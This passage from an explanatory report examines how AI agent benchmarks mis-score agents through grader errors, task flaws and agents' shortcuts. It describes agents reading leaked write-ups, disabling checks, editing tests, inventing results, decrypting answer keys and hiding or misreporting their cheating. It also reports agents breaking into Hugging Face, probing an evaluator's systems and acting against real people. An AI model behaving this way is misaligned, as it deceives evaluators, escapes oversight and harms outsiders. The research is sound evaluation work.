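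A weakness of the model is its unexamined notion of "truly solved". People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a task has been solved, and several of the results below depend on what they count as solved.

### Correct work that fails

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to find out how often graders reject good work. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop programs. Two AI models judged every run from its log and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

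They concluded that 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3%, were wrongly counted as failures. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. For example, one agent had to find the single-book recommendations among the top ten posts in a forum about books. It listed all five correctly, but the grader marked its answer as a failure. The other seven cases were broken tasks. One required the agent to report the computer's battery percentage, but the test ran on a virtual machine with no battery. In another, the agent had to search the web for a place to eat, but DuckDuckGo returned an error and Google then showed a CAPTCHA.

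The 15.3% can't be used as $f$ in the model because it is a share of failures, whereas $f$ is a share of true solutions and depends on how many tasks the agent passed. The 16 grader errors are 10.7% of the failures. If that rate applied to an agent that scored 40%, and every pass was genuine, the agent would really have solved about 46% of the tasks and the grader would have rejected 14% of its true solutions. For an agent that scored 80%, the same assumptions give a true share of about 82% and a rejection rate of only 3%.

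The estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the judges often disagreed. Of the 104 failure verdicts that every judge reviewed, one AI model considered 7.7% wrong and one group of people considered 20.2% wrong. Results also varied by benchmark. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks records in a business program, but five of the 23 runs from AssistantBench involved broken tasks on the live web. They reviewed no passes, so the audit can't show whether the scores were too low overall.

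Other researchers have found similar errors in newer tests. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, had its task contributors examine the agents' work, and they found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures. *VeriCUA* (2026) examined 28 runs that its AI grader for computer use had passed but the official grader of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had failed. The official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

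CAPTCHAs are a different kind of problem, because the grader correctly marks the task as unfinished. Kapoor and colleagues count them among the incidental obstacles that make benchmarks understate what agents can do, along with fragile buttons and limits on how often a program may use a website. Hosting the websites privately does not always remove these obstacles. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that rate limits on WebArena's own copies of websites kept agents from completing tasks. In the model, these failures lower $p$ itself, so even a perfect grader would leave them in the score.

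### Passing by doing nothing

The best-known cases of a benchmark wrongly passing an agent come from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, the agent talks to a customer, follows the company's rules and changes bookings in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and declines. The grader passes this agent because the database hasn't changed, so it also passes an agent that does nothing.

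Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent, which returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while a real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. In the model, the do-nothing agent has a $p$ of zero and a $c$ of 38%. Other agents' scores aren't necessarily inflated by 38 points, because a real agent may pass the same tasks by checking the rules and refusing properly, or fail them by giving a refund it should have refused. But you can't tell from a real agent's score alone how many of its passes required any knowledge of the rules.

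They use this case to separate two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. The refund task lacks task validity, because the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. SWE-bench Verified falls short on outcome validity, because a faulty repair can pass if the hidden tests miss the fault. When other researchers added tests, about a quarter of the top 50 places on the leaderboard changed.

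Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its graders tested them on too few kinds of input. On WebArena, flaws in how the grader compared text inflated scores by 5.2%.

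These problems persisted after people knew about them. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the official graders of six benchmarks, in which a defect counted as confirmed only after someone had run an attempt that exposed it. Some of the graders' errors were too strict, but more were too lenient. One grader, meant to check which genes an agent had identified as differing in activity, did not penalise wrong genes, so an agent could list any number without losing credit. The audit also covered 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 33 tasks, the grader accepted an agent that did almost the right thing, though it rejected one that did nothing. In another 24, an agent that did nothing still passed the database check.

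The audits do not show whether benchmarks overstate or understate ability overall. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, while the checklist and the grader audit mostly covered defects in tasks and graders. To estimate how often one benchmark wrongly passes or wrongly fails one agent, someone would need to regrade a random sample of the agent's passes and failures.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

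In other cases the grader works as intended, but its standard is lower than the one people would apply at work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would accept them. Most of the changes had passed the hidden tests, and the reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

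Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so an agent whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

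How many of the other half are wrong passes depends on what the test is for. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug or broke other code, so passing them was an error by any standard. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Passing these was correct if "solved" means that the reported bug is gone, but not if it means that the project could use the change as it stands. Under the stricter definition, an agent that scored 60% with half its passes unacceptable would have solved only 30% of the tasks, and the grader would have passed 43% of the tasks it did not solve.

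The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. Other choices favored the agents. METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review, so the agent that left three stray scripts beside its fix for the username bug would not have been penalized for them. METR also told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include its own tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, and the gap may well be different for current models.

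METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid fixes. The maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid fix for only one bug. By the maintainers' standard, wrong passes seem to have been a much bigger problem than wrong rejections for these projects and models.

### Correct work that is unsafe

ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, grades correctness and safety separately. A safety criterion might require the agent to keep private information out of an email. In December 2026, Koc and colleagues counted 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, of which 4,560 (11.2%) failed at least one safety criterion. ShellBench counts those 4,560 attempts as failures, but a benchmark that graded only correctness would have passed them.

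The 11.2% comes from a fallible grader. When people rechecked a sample of the AI judge's safety decisions, they confirmed only 10 of its 17 failures, which suggests that many of the 4,560 may be false alarms. They also disagreed with three of its 84 passes. That error rate is low, but the tasks the judge graded average about four safety criteria each, so the judge could be missing many unsafe attempts. Because the sample is small, the true number could be higher or lower. Koc and colleagues did not measure how harmful the failures were, so a trivial lapse counts the same as a serious one.

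Strict grading can also make a score misleading. In ShellBench's dinner task, 828 of 846 attempts (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed. Another 518 failed solely because they did not name all the files that supported the choice. These failures are legitimate, because the instructions asked for the files and a user would need them to check the answer. But someone who saw only the pass rate would probably think that agents are bad at choosing restaurants.

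### Small budgets

An agent's score also depends on how much the testers spend on each attempt. Nobody can spend as much on each of several hundred tasks as Carlini spent on his compiler, so benchmarks use short tasks and tight limits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of an agent's upper bound.

Even modest differences in budget affect scores. Koc and colleagues ran each model at three effort settings, which control how much it reasons before it acts. Of the 19 models, 18 scored higher at the top setting than at the bottom one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%. The exception, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, fell by 4.1 points. The setting also changed the ranking. At the lowest effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 50.5%, almost ten points behind the older GPT-6 Astra. At the highest, it led all the models with 66.4%, at an estimated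 cost of 77 cents per attempt.

These settings are far from testing what an agent can do with a budget like Carlini's, so extrapolating from them would be a mistake. The results still show that a score for GPT-6.2 Astra is incomplete without the effort setting, just as a SWE-bench score is without the scaffold.

### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each pass 60% of their attempts. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task. The first is much more useful because people can learn which jobs to give it, but this difference only shows up if the benchmark runs each task more than once.

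GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts on ShellBench. When it tried the same task three times under the same conditions, it passed at least once in 75.1% of cases and all three times in 48.8%. If its chance of passing had been 62.5% on every task, it would have passed at least once about 95% of the time and all three times only 24% of the time. So it could do some tasks nearly always and others almost never, but in about a quarter of cases the result changed from one attempt to the next. Some of that variation may come from the AI judge. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge graded each attempt only once.

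Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. They divided reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong) and safety (how much harm the failures do). They tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks.

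To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and calculated the share of successes, $\hat{p}_t$. The score for the task is:

$$(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

The consistency measure ignores ability, so an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The final score is the average over all tasks. Robustness was tested by rewording the instructions, changing the data format and making the tools fail at random. Predictability was tested by asking the agent after each task how confident it was and comparing its answer with the result.

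Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the request was reworded. However, newer models gave more accurate confidence estimates and broke the rules of the customer-service tasks less often.

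Rabanser and colleagues tested only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have made the same models more reliable. They also chose which measures to combine into an overall score, and other choices could be reasonable. Their newest models date from mid-2026, though the ShellBench results suggest that inconsistency is still a problem for later ones.

How much an agent's errors matter depends on whether someone checks its work. If a programmer reviews everything an agent writes, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can save a lot of effort. An agent with the same average success rate may be unusable for issuing refunds with nobody watching if its errors are unpredictable.

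### Why imperfect benchmarks are still useful

Many of these flaws can be fixed. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. On τ-bench, other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' accuracy rose, and their confidence matched their results more closely, since a faulty answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. More recent developers have used the checklist from the start. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), pilot runs exposed several shortcuts, and the final design closes them by keeping the agent away from the test data and having a separate agent compute the score. But repairing a published benchmark makes its new scores harder to compare with the old ones.

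A flawed benchmark can also track progress without being fixed. In the model, if two agents face the same error rates, and those rates add up to less than 100%, the agent that truly solves more tasks always gets the higher score, even though both scores are wrong. The same is true of one developer's models over time.

METR's results give this argument some support. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both the test scores and the maintainers' judgements improved, but not at the same pace. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, so the maintainers accepted only a few more than before. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure. METR says it is not claiming that benchmarks have no signal, and it recommends treating them as one piece of evidence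 among several.

Using several benchmarks at once can also help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that each mathematics test has its own quirks and errors, but if scores on many such tests rise and fall together, and track scores on unrelated skills less closely, they probably share a signal about mathematical ability. This only works if the tests have different flaws. Jacobs and Wallach warn that several programs for predicting reoffending use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so the programs would agree with one another even where arrests are misleading. Similarly, ten coding benchmarks that all grade by running tests could agree closely without showing whether maintainers would accept the code.

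A benchmark score is hardest to defend as an imperfect proxy for ability when the grader's error rates change as models improve. Suppose a hypothetical agent solves half the tasks on a benchmark whose grader rejects 10% of correct solutions. If the grader also accepts 5% of the agent's failures, the agent scores 47.5%. If its successor solves no more tasks but gets 25% of its failures accepted, it scores 57.5%, and the developer can report a ten-point gain. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, which is a reason to expect something like this. They mention models that learn to always guess on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing raises the score, but a doctor relying on the model would be better off if it admitted when it did not know.

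## How capable agents pass tests by shortcuts

An agent with internet access can look up the fix for the username bug in Django's current public code instead of remembering it or working it out. OpenAI's o3 model passed two SWE-bench Verified tasks by finding and reading a later version of the code it was supposed to repair. Hamin and Edelman reported this in 2025 after searching old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. The repairs passed the hidden tests, but they only show that o3 could look up a fix, which a programmer facing a new bug can't do.

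A shortcut is a way to pass a test without doing the work the test was meant to require. Most researchers call this cheating, but their definitions differ. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI audit counts actions that go against what the evaluator intended, whether or not anyone stated a rule and whether or not the model understood it. NIST's definition suits measurement better, because a copied answer makes the score misleading either way. But cheating in NIST's sense is weak evidence of dishonesty, since an agent that has a search tool and no instructions against using it may be doing what a sensible employee would do.

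### Contamination, guesses and unexpected solutions

A model that reproduces the username fix because it saw it in training is contaminated, while an agent that looks it up on GitHub during the test is taking a shortcut. CAISI calls the second case "solution contamination", so the terms are easy to confuse. The two problems need different remedies. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up the fix, but a model can still remember it from training. Writing the test after the model was trained prevents contamination, but the agent may still find the answers if someone has posted them.

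Guessing is harder to classify. In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent must break into a practice system or decode a file to find a secret string, called the flag, which it submits as proof of success. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such challenges, CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess a flag at least once, and that no guess worked. CAISI lists these guesses as unsuccessful cheating, but other researchers don't count them as cheating. Although a correct guess on a single task is luck, guessing is a shortcut on tests that regularly reward it, such as the multiple-choice medical questions.

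A solution can also surprise the evaluator and still be legitimate. In many capture-the-flag challenges, the agent wins by making the target server run a command that prints the flag. If the agent runs the same command on its own machine and finds a copy of the flag left there, it passes without breaking into the server.

A less obvious case comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server. One task counted as solved if the server stopped responding, and GPT-4o achieved this by flooding it with data. CAISI judged this a shortcut because the test was about the known vulnerability, although CAISI's instructions hadn't required the agent to use it. The same attack would have been a fair solution if the test had been about disabling servers, since a real attacker with that goal wouldn't care how the server went down.

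### The main kinds of shortcut

Many benchmarks use problems whose solutions are already public. Competitors write up capture-the-flag challenges after the contest, and CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 solving a Cybench challenge using these write-ups. Some benchmarks are stored on public websites along with their answers. NIST cites a test by the company Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% when they were blocked from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

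Evaluators also leave answers in the test environment by mistake, where agents can find them without internet access. SWE-bench tasks come with the project's git history, a record of changes to the code, and users found that agents could sometimes find the project's later bug fix there. CAISI discovered that the configuration file of one Cybench task contained the flag.

In other cases the agent satisfies the grader without seeing an answer or doing the task. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail under certain conditions, it disabled the check, and the tests passed. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with changes that clearly would not have worked as real fixes. Many such attempts fail. For example, several models edited the test files, but SWE-bench restores those files before grading.

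### Why a flaw can go unnoticed

Any agent with internet access could read the write-ups of the Cybench challenges. CAISI checked the logs of at least 11 models and found that only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest, had used the write-ups to solve a challenge.

A flaw affects scores only if an agent can notice it and exploit it. A weak agent may never think of searching for a write-up, or may find one and be unable to follow it. Someone who checks the benchmark with weak agents will see plausible scores and may reasonably conclude that the test is sound. A stronger model then scores higher partly because it can exploit the flaw, even though the benchmark hasn't changed. In the error model, this is an increase in the share of unsolved tasks that the grader passes.

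*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that better benchmark design can't replace reading the logs, partly because even if designers close the loopholes they know about, more capable agents will probably find others.

### The Dreadnode study

In July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode reported in *Every Model Cheats* that successful shortcuts were common, whereas CAISI's figures had suggested they were rare. The researchers tested 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench. The agents could use a command line, Python, files and a web search tool, and had up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps for each challenge.

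Each of the 22 models tried each of the 23 challenges once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating or forbid web searches. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the surrounding system. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions, warned that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure. The researchers audited every run but left Grok 4.20's 23 runs under the standard prompt out of the results, because it had barely attempted the challenges.

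The audit had four stages. An AI judge read each log, and a program then searched the log for suspicious patterns, such as a web search that included the name of the original competition. The judge reconsidered cases where the program had found something the judge had missed, and a person settled any remaining disputes.

| Prompt | Runs | Passed | Passed without cheating | Passed with cheating | Runs with any attempt to cheat |
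|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) | 78 | 33.0% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) | 30 | 18.6% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) | 11 | 8.5% |

Under the baseline prompt, the agents cheated in 78 of their 210 passes, or 37.1%. The share of runs that they passed without cheating is therefore:

$$41.5\% \times (1 - 0.371) \approx 26.1\%$$

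Of the 22 models, 21 tried to cheat at least once under the baseline prompt. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, didn't pass any challenges. Cheating hid large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both passed 19 challenges, but GPT-5.5 passed 15 without cheating and Opus 4.8 only 8.

The agents' true ability was probably higher than 26.1%, and the inflation from cheating smaller than 15 points. An agent that looks up an answer might also have been able to find it by itself. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.8 passed 20 challenges and cheated on none of them, so its baseline score of 19 was a better guide to its ability than its eight clean passes. The study also counts a run as cheating if the agent searched for a write-up, even if the search found nothing. Across all the models, the share of clean passes rose to 36.0% under the standard prompt, and by that measure the baseline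 score overstated ability by about six points.

The six-point figure is also rough because each model tried each challenge only once per prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's result can vary by about four challenges out of 23 by chance. If the audit missed some cheating under the standard prompt, the real overstatement was larger.

The agents depended on cheating to pass some challenges. Under the baseline prompt, they passed three of the hardest challenges a total of 20 times, and cheated every time. Under all the prompts combined, they passed these three without cheating only once in 195 attempts.

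Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many challenges a model could solve and how often it tried to cheat. But their table suggests that stronger models gain more from cheating. Under the baseline prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cheat on 12 challenges and passed one, while Opus 4.8 tried on 15 and passed 11. Some of that difference must come from Opus 4.8 being better at the challenges themselves.

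### Why earlier audits found less

Hamin and Edelman had put cheating at 0.3% of all Cybench logs, whereas Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4% (78 of 506), which is still about 50 times as high as Hamin and Edelman's. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an audit called Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench logs, or 3.4%, a figure that can be compared directly with the 37.1%.

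Part of the gap comes from what each audit counted. Hamin and Edelman counted only solutions that succeeded because of cheating, and they describe their figure as a lower bound. Dreadnode counted every pass in which the agent had tried to cheat, whether or not the attempt helped. CAISI's agents also reached the internet through the command line or Python, while Dreadnode's had a search tool, which makes looking for a write-up a more obvious step. Most of the models in CAISI's logs were older, and its audit covered all 40 Cybench challenges, while Dreadnode's covered the 23 of medium difficulty.

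Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. This could be true of some audits, but it's a poor explanation for CAISI's low figure. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its Cybench prompt did not forbid agents from looking up flags or write-ups.

Measuring how much each difference matters would require applying both methods to the same logs. The newer models and the search tool probably matter a good deal. If so, the 0.3% may have been roughly right for the agents of its time, but it would be a mistake to use it for the agents of 2026 or to assume that Dreadnode's rate applies to agents without a search tool.

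### Shortcuts in other benchmarks

Agents also take shortcuts outside cybersecurity. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They used an AI tool to search some of the logs for shortcuts and other behaviour that the scores did not reflect, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

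On AssistantBench, which asks agents to find information on the web, there are eight documented cases of an agent coming across the official answer, either in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one answer in the dataset but carried on without using it, and GPT-4.1 did much the same after finding an answer in a paper's summary. So an auditor can't treat every visit to a page with the answer as a shortcut, and has to read what the agent did next.

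Other agents made up results. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the findings of a scientific paper by running its code. One agent could not get the code to work, so it guessed the results from what it knew about the methods. Another typed invented values into the script. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, an agent returned a table of zeros instead of calculating the numbers the task required.

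The team also found a leak caused entirely by people. A scaffold for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, gave the agent worked examples, and some of them were actual test tasks. The researchers noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results. The leak affected the score the same way a shortcut would, although the agents had only read their instructions.

AISI used an AI monitor to read the logs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that all five models in the study tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Dreadnode found a rate of 56.5% for GPT-5.4 under its baseline prompt and 8.7% under its severe prompt. AISI's tasks come with rules, which may explain why its figure for GPT-5.4 is closer to Dreadnode's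 lower one.

Like Dreadnode, AISI saw no clear trend between capability and attempts to cheat, and it thinks the details of a model's training matter more. But in a study cited by NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models coding tasks that could not be passed honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. These results are somewhat at odds, but the methods differ too much to settle the question. AISI points out that the danger can grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, since a more capable model may find shortcuts that are harder to detect or do more harm.

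AISI set up one challenge incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for other ways to pass and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but failed, and no information leaked.

### When the agent recognises the test

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its designers encrypted the answers so that nobody would come across them by accident. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had got past this protection on two questions.

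The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes an agent that first searched for answers legitimately, processing about 30 million tokens in one case. After hundreds of failed searches, it noted how oddly specific the question was and inferred that it might come from a test. It went through candidate benchmarks, identified the right one, and found the encrypted answers and the publicly available means of decrypting them. It then confirmed the answer to one question with an ordinary search and submitted the decrypted answer to the other directly.

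Two questions out of 1,266 make almost no difference to the score. The agent's failed attempts matter more. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed only because of technical obstacles, such as a file format its tools couldn't read. In four cases, it spent so much effort on identifying the benchmark that it never gave a usable answer. The encryption was enough to stop agents from finding an answer by accident, but not to stop one that was looking for the answer key. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour a failure of alignment, because it had put no restrictions on how the agent could search. However, it recommended that evaluators treat protecting a test as a continuing contest with the models.

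The shortcut depended on evaluation awareness. A model that suspects it is being tested may say so in its output or reasoning, or the suspicion may be visible only in its internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Opus 4.6 stated its suspicions in the BrowseComp runs, but it usually doesn't. In AISI tests cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions.

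Anthropic's latest figures, published in November 2026, come from examining models' internal activity. In 43% of the audit logs for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found evidence that Mythos was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

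Recognising a test can evidently make an agent either more or less likely to take a shortcut. In the BrowseComp runs, it led to one. But in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task designed to tempt agents into a shortcut and added a line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate of cheating in a test that the model recognises may be weak evidence of how it behaves at work.

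Agents sometimes go well beyond the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were initially reported to be looking for answers, but iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that they already had answers and were trying to hide how they got them.

### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. In the Dreadnode study, this reduced the share of runs in which agents tried to cheat from 33.0% under the baseline prompt to 18.6% under the standard prompt and 8.5% under the severe one. The agents also passed more challenges honestly. But eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating under the severe prompt.

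Models responded very differently to the prompts. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of challenges under the baseline prompt and none under the severe one, while Qwen3 Coder Next tried on 17.4% under all three. Cheating attempts that involved the web fell from 161 to 25, but attempts to find the flag in the agent's own environment rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that had never done this under the baseline prompt began to. These numbers are small, and some of the change may be chance. Still, an evaluator who forbids web searches should probably also check what the agent can find in the test environment.

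Some agents broke the rule after acknowledging it in their reasoning. In one run under the severe prompt, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up and noted in its reasoning that it should not read the document. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened the write-up and used the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues found seven such cases under the severe prompt.

Clear rules also make comparisons fairer. NIST notes that loopholes in a benchmark effectively penalise models that follow the spirit of the instructions. But rules can be too strict. CAISI once told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any further information about a vulnerability, even though it considered it perfectly reasonable for them to download the software's source code, as a human researcher would, so an agent that obeyed the rule would have looked less capable than it was.

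Restricting internet access is a more reliable way to keep agents from looking up published answers. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. For cybersecurity, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites, because it had seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after agents acted against real people outside the task, AISI tightened that access and began to monitor its highest-risk tests as they run. Restricting access makes results easier to interpret but makes the test less like real work, and it doesn't help if the answer is already in the environment or the grader is easy to satisfy.

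Evaluators can also read the logs and discount passes that involved cheating, but only when they find the cheating. Dreadnode's AI judge tended to overlook evidence in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log in the study had about 111. The researchers therefore added the pattern search, but it can only find patterns that someone has thought of. AISI also treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. It reviews the logs behind its published results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results.

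When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. An agent's explanations can also mislead human readers. peralice skimmed some of Fable 5.2's runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On closer reading, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

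### Shortcuts in long, open-ended runs

Agents also take shortcuts in long, open-ended runs. Sumner's agents put empty placeholders into Bun's code, the same kind of shortcut as o4-mini disabling a check. The invented phone number in the App Store experiment was similar. The consequences can also be worse in real settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 AISI test runs with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

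Open-ended tasks are partly protected from shortcuts because nobody has published the answer to a task that nobody has done before, and people study the logs closely enough to notice things like placeholders. But these tasks are usually hard, and agents seem to take more shortcuts when they are stuck. In the Dreadnode study, under the baseline prompt, agents tried to cheat in 86.4% of runs on a challenge that none of them solved honestly, and in none of the runs on one that most of them solved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on another challenge for more than 200 messages before it searched for a write-up. An agent that works for two weeks will probably get stuck many times, and each time it may look for an easier way to produce something that appears finished.

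## Why repairing a benchmark breaks comparison over time

When evaluators learn that agents have been copying fixes from a project's git history, the natural remedy is to delete the history. This makes the test better but also harder, so nobody can fairly compare agents tested after the change with those tested before it.

This is how reproducibility and long-term validity come to pull apart. The argument has four premises:

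1. To compare models from different years, evaluators have to give them the same tasks in the same environment and grade them the same way.
2. Some flaws in a test only start to matter when stronger models take it.
3. Repairing these flaws changes the tasks, the environment or the grader.
4. Scores for older models on the repaired test require new runs, which may be expensive or impossible.

If all four are true, evaluators who find a flaw must choose between an unbroken series of scores and a valid test. They face this choice often. Kapoor and colleagues list five well-known benchmarks that had successors within two years: SWE-bench, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench, METR's time-horizon tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

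### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the developers accidentally left the answers to 20 of them in a folder the agent can open. An older model passes 40 tasks. Two years later a newer model passes 70, and its logs show that it opened the folder. The developers delete the answers and run the newer model again, and it passes 55. They can't rerun the older model because the company that made it has withdrawn it.

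| | Version 1 (answers left in) | Version 2 (answers removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | Unknown |
| Newer model | 70% | 55% |

The newer model scores 30 points higher than the older one on version 1, partly because it read the answers. Subtracting the older model's 40% on version 1 from the newer model's 55% on version 2 gives an improvement of 15 points, but this is right only if the older model never used the folder. If the older model passed ten tasks by using the folder and could not have passed them otherwise, it would score 30% on version 2, and the real improvement would be 25 points.

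A repair can also raise scores, and by different amounts for different models. Suppose the grader had instead rejected every solution to the 20 faulty tasks, and that the older model actually solves 40% of them and the newer one 70%. Fixing the grader would add 8 points to the older model's score and 14 to the newer one's. So evaluators can't correct the old scores by adding the same number to each.

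### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, underestimated agents' abilities. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes, some issue descriptions were too vague, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version released in 2024, did little to disrupt comparison with older results because it mainly left out bad tasks. Anyone who had kept an older agent's task-by-task results could calculate its score on the remaining 500.

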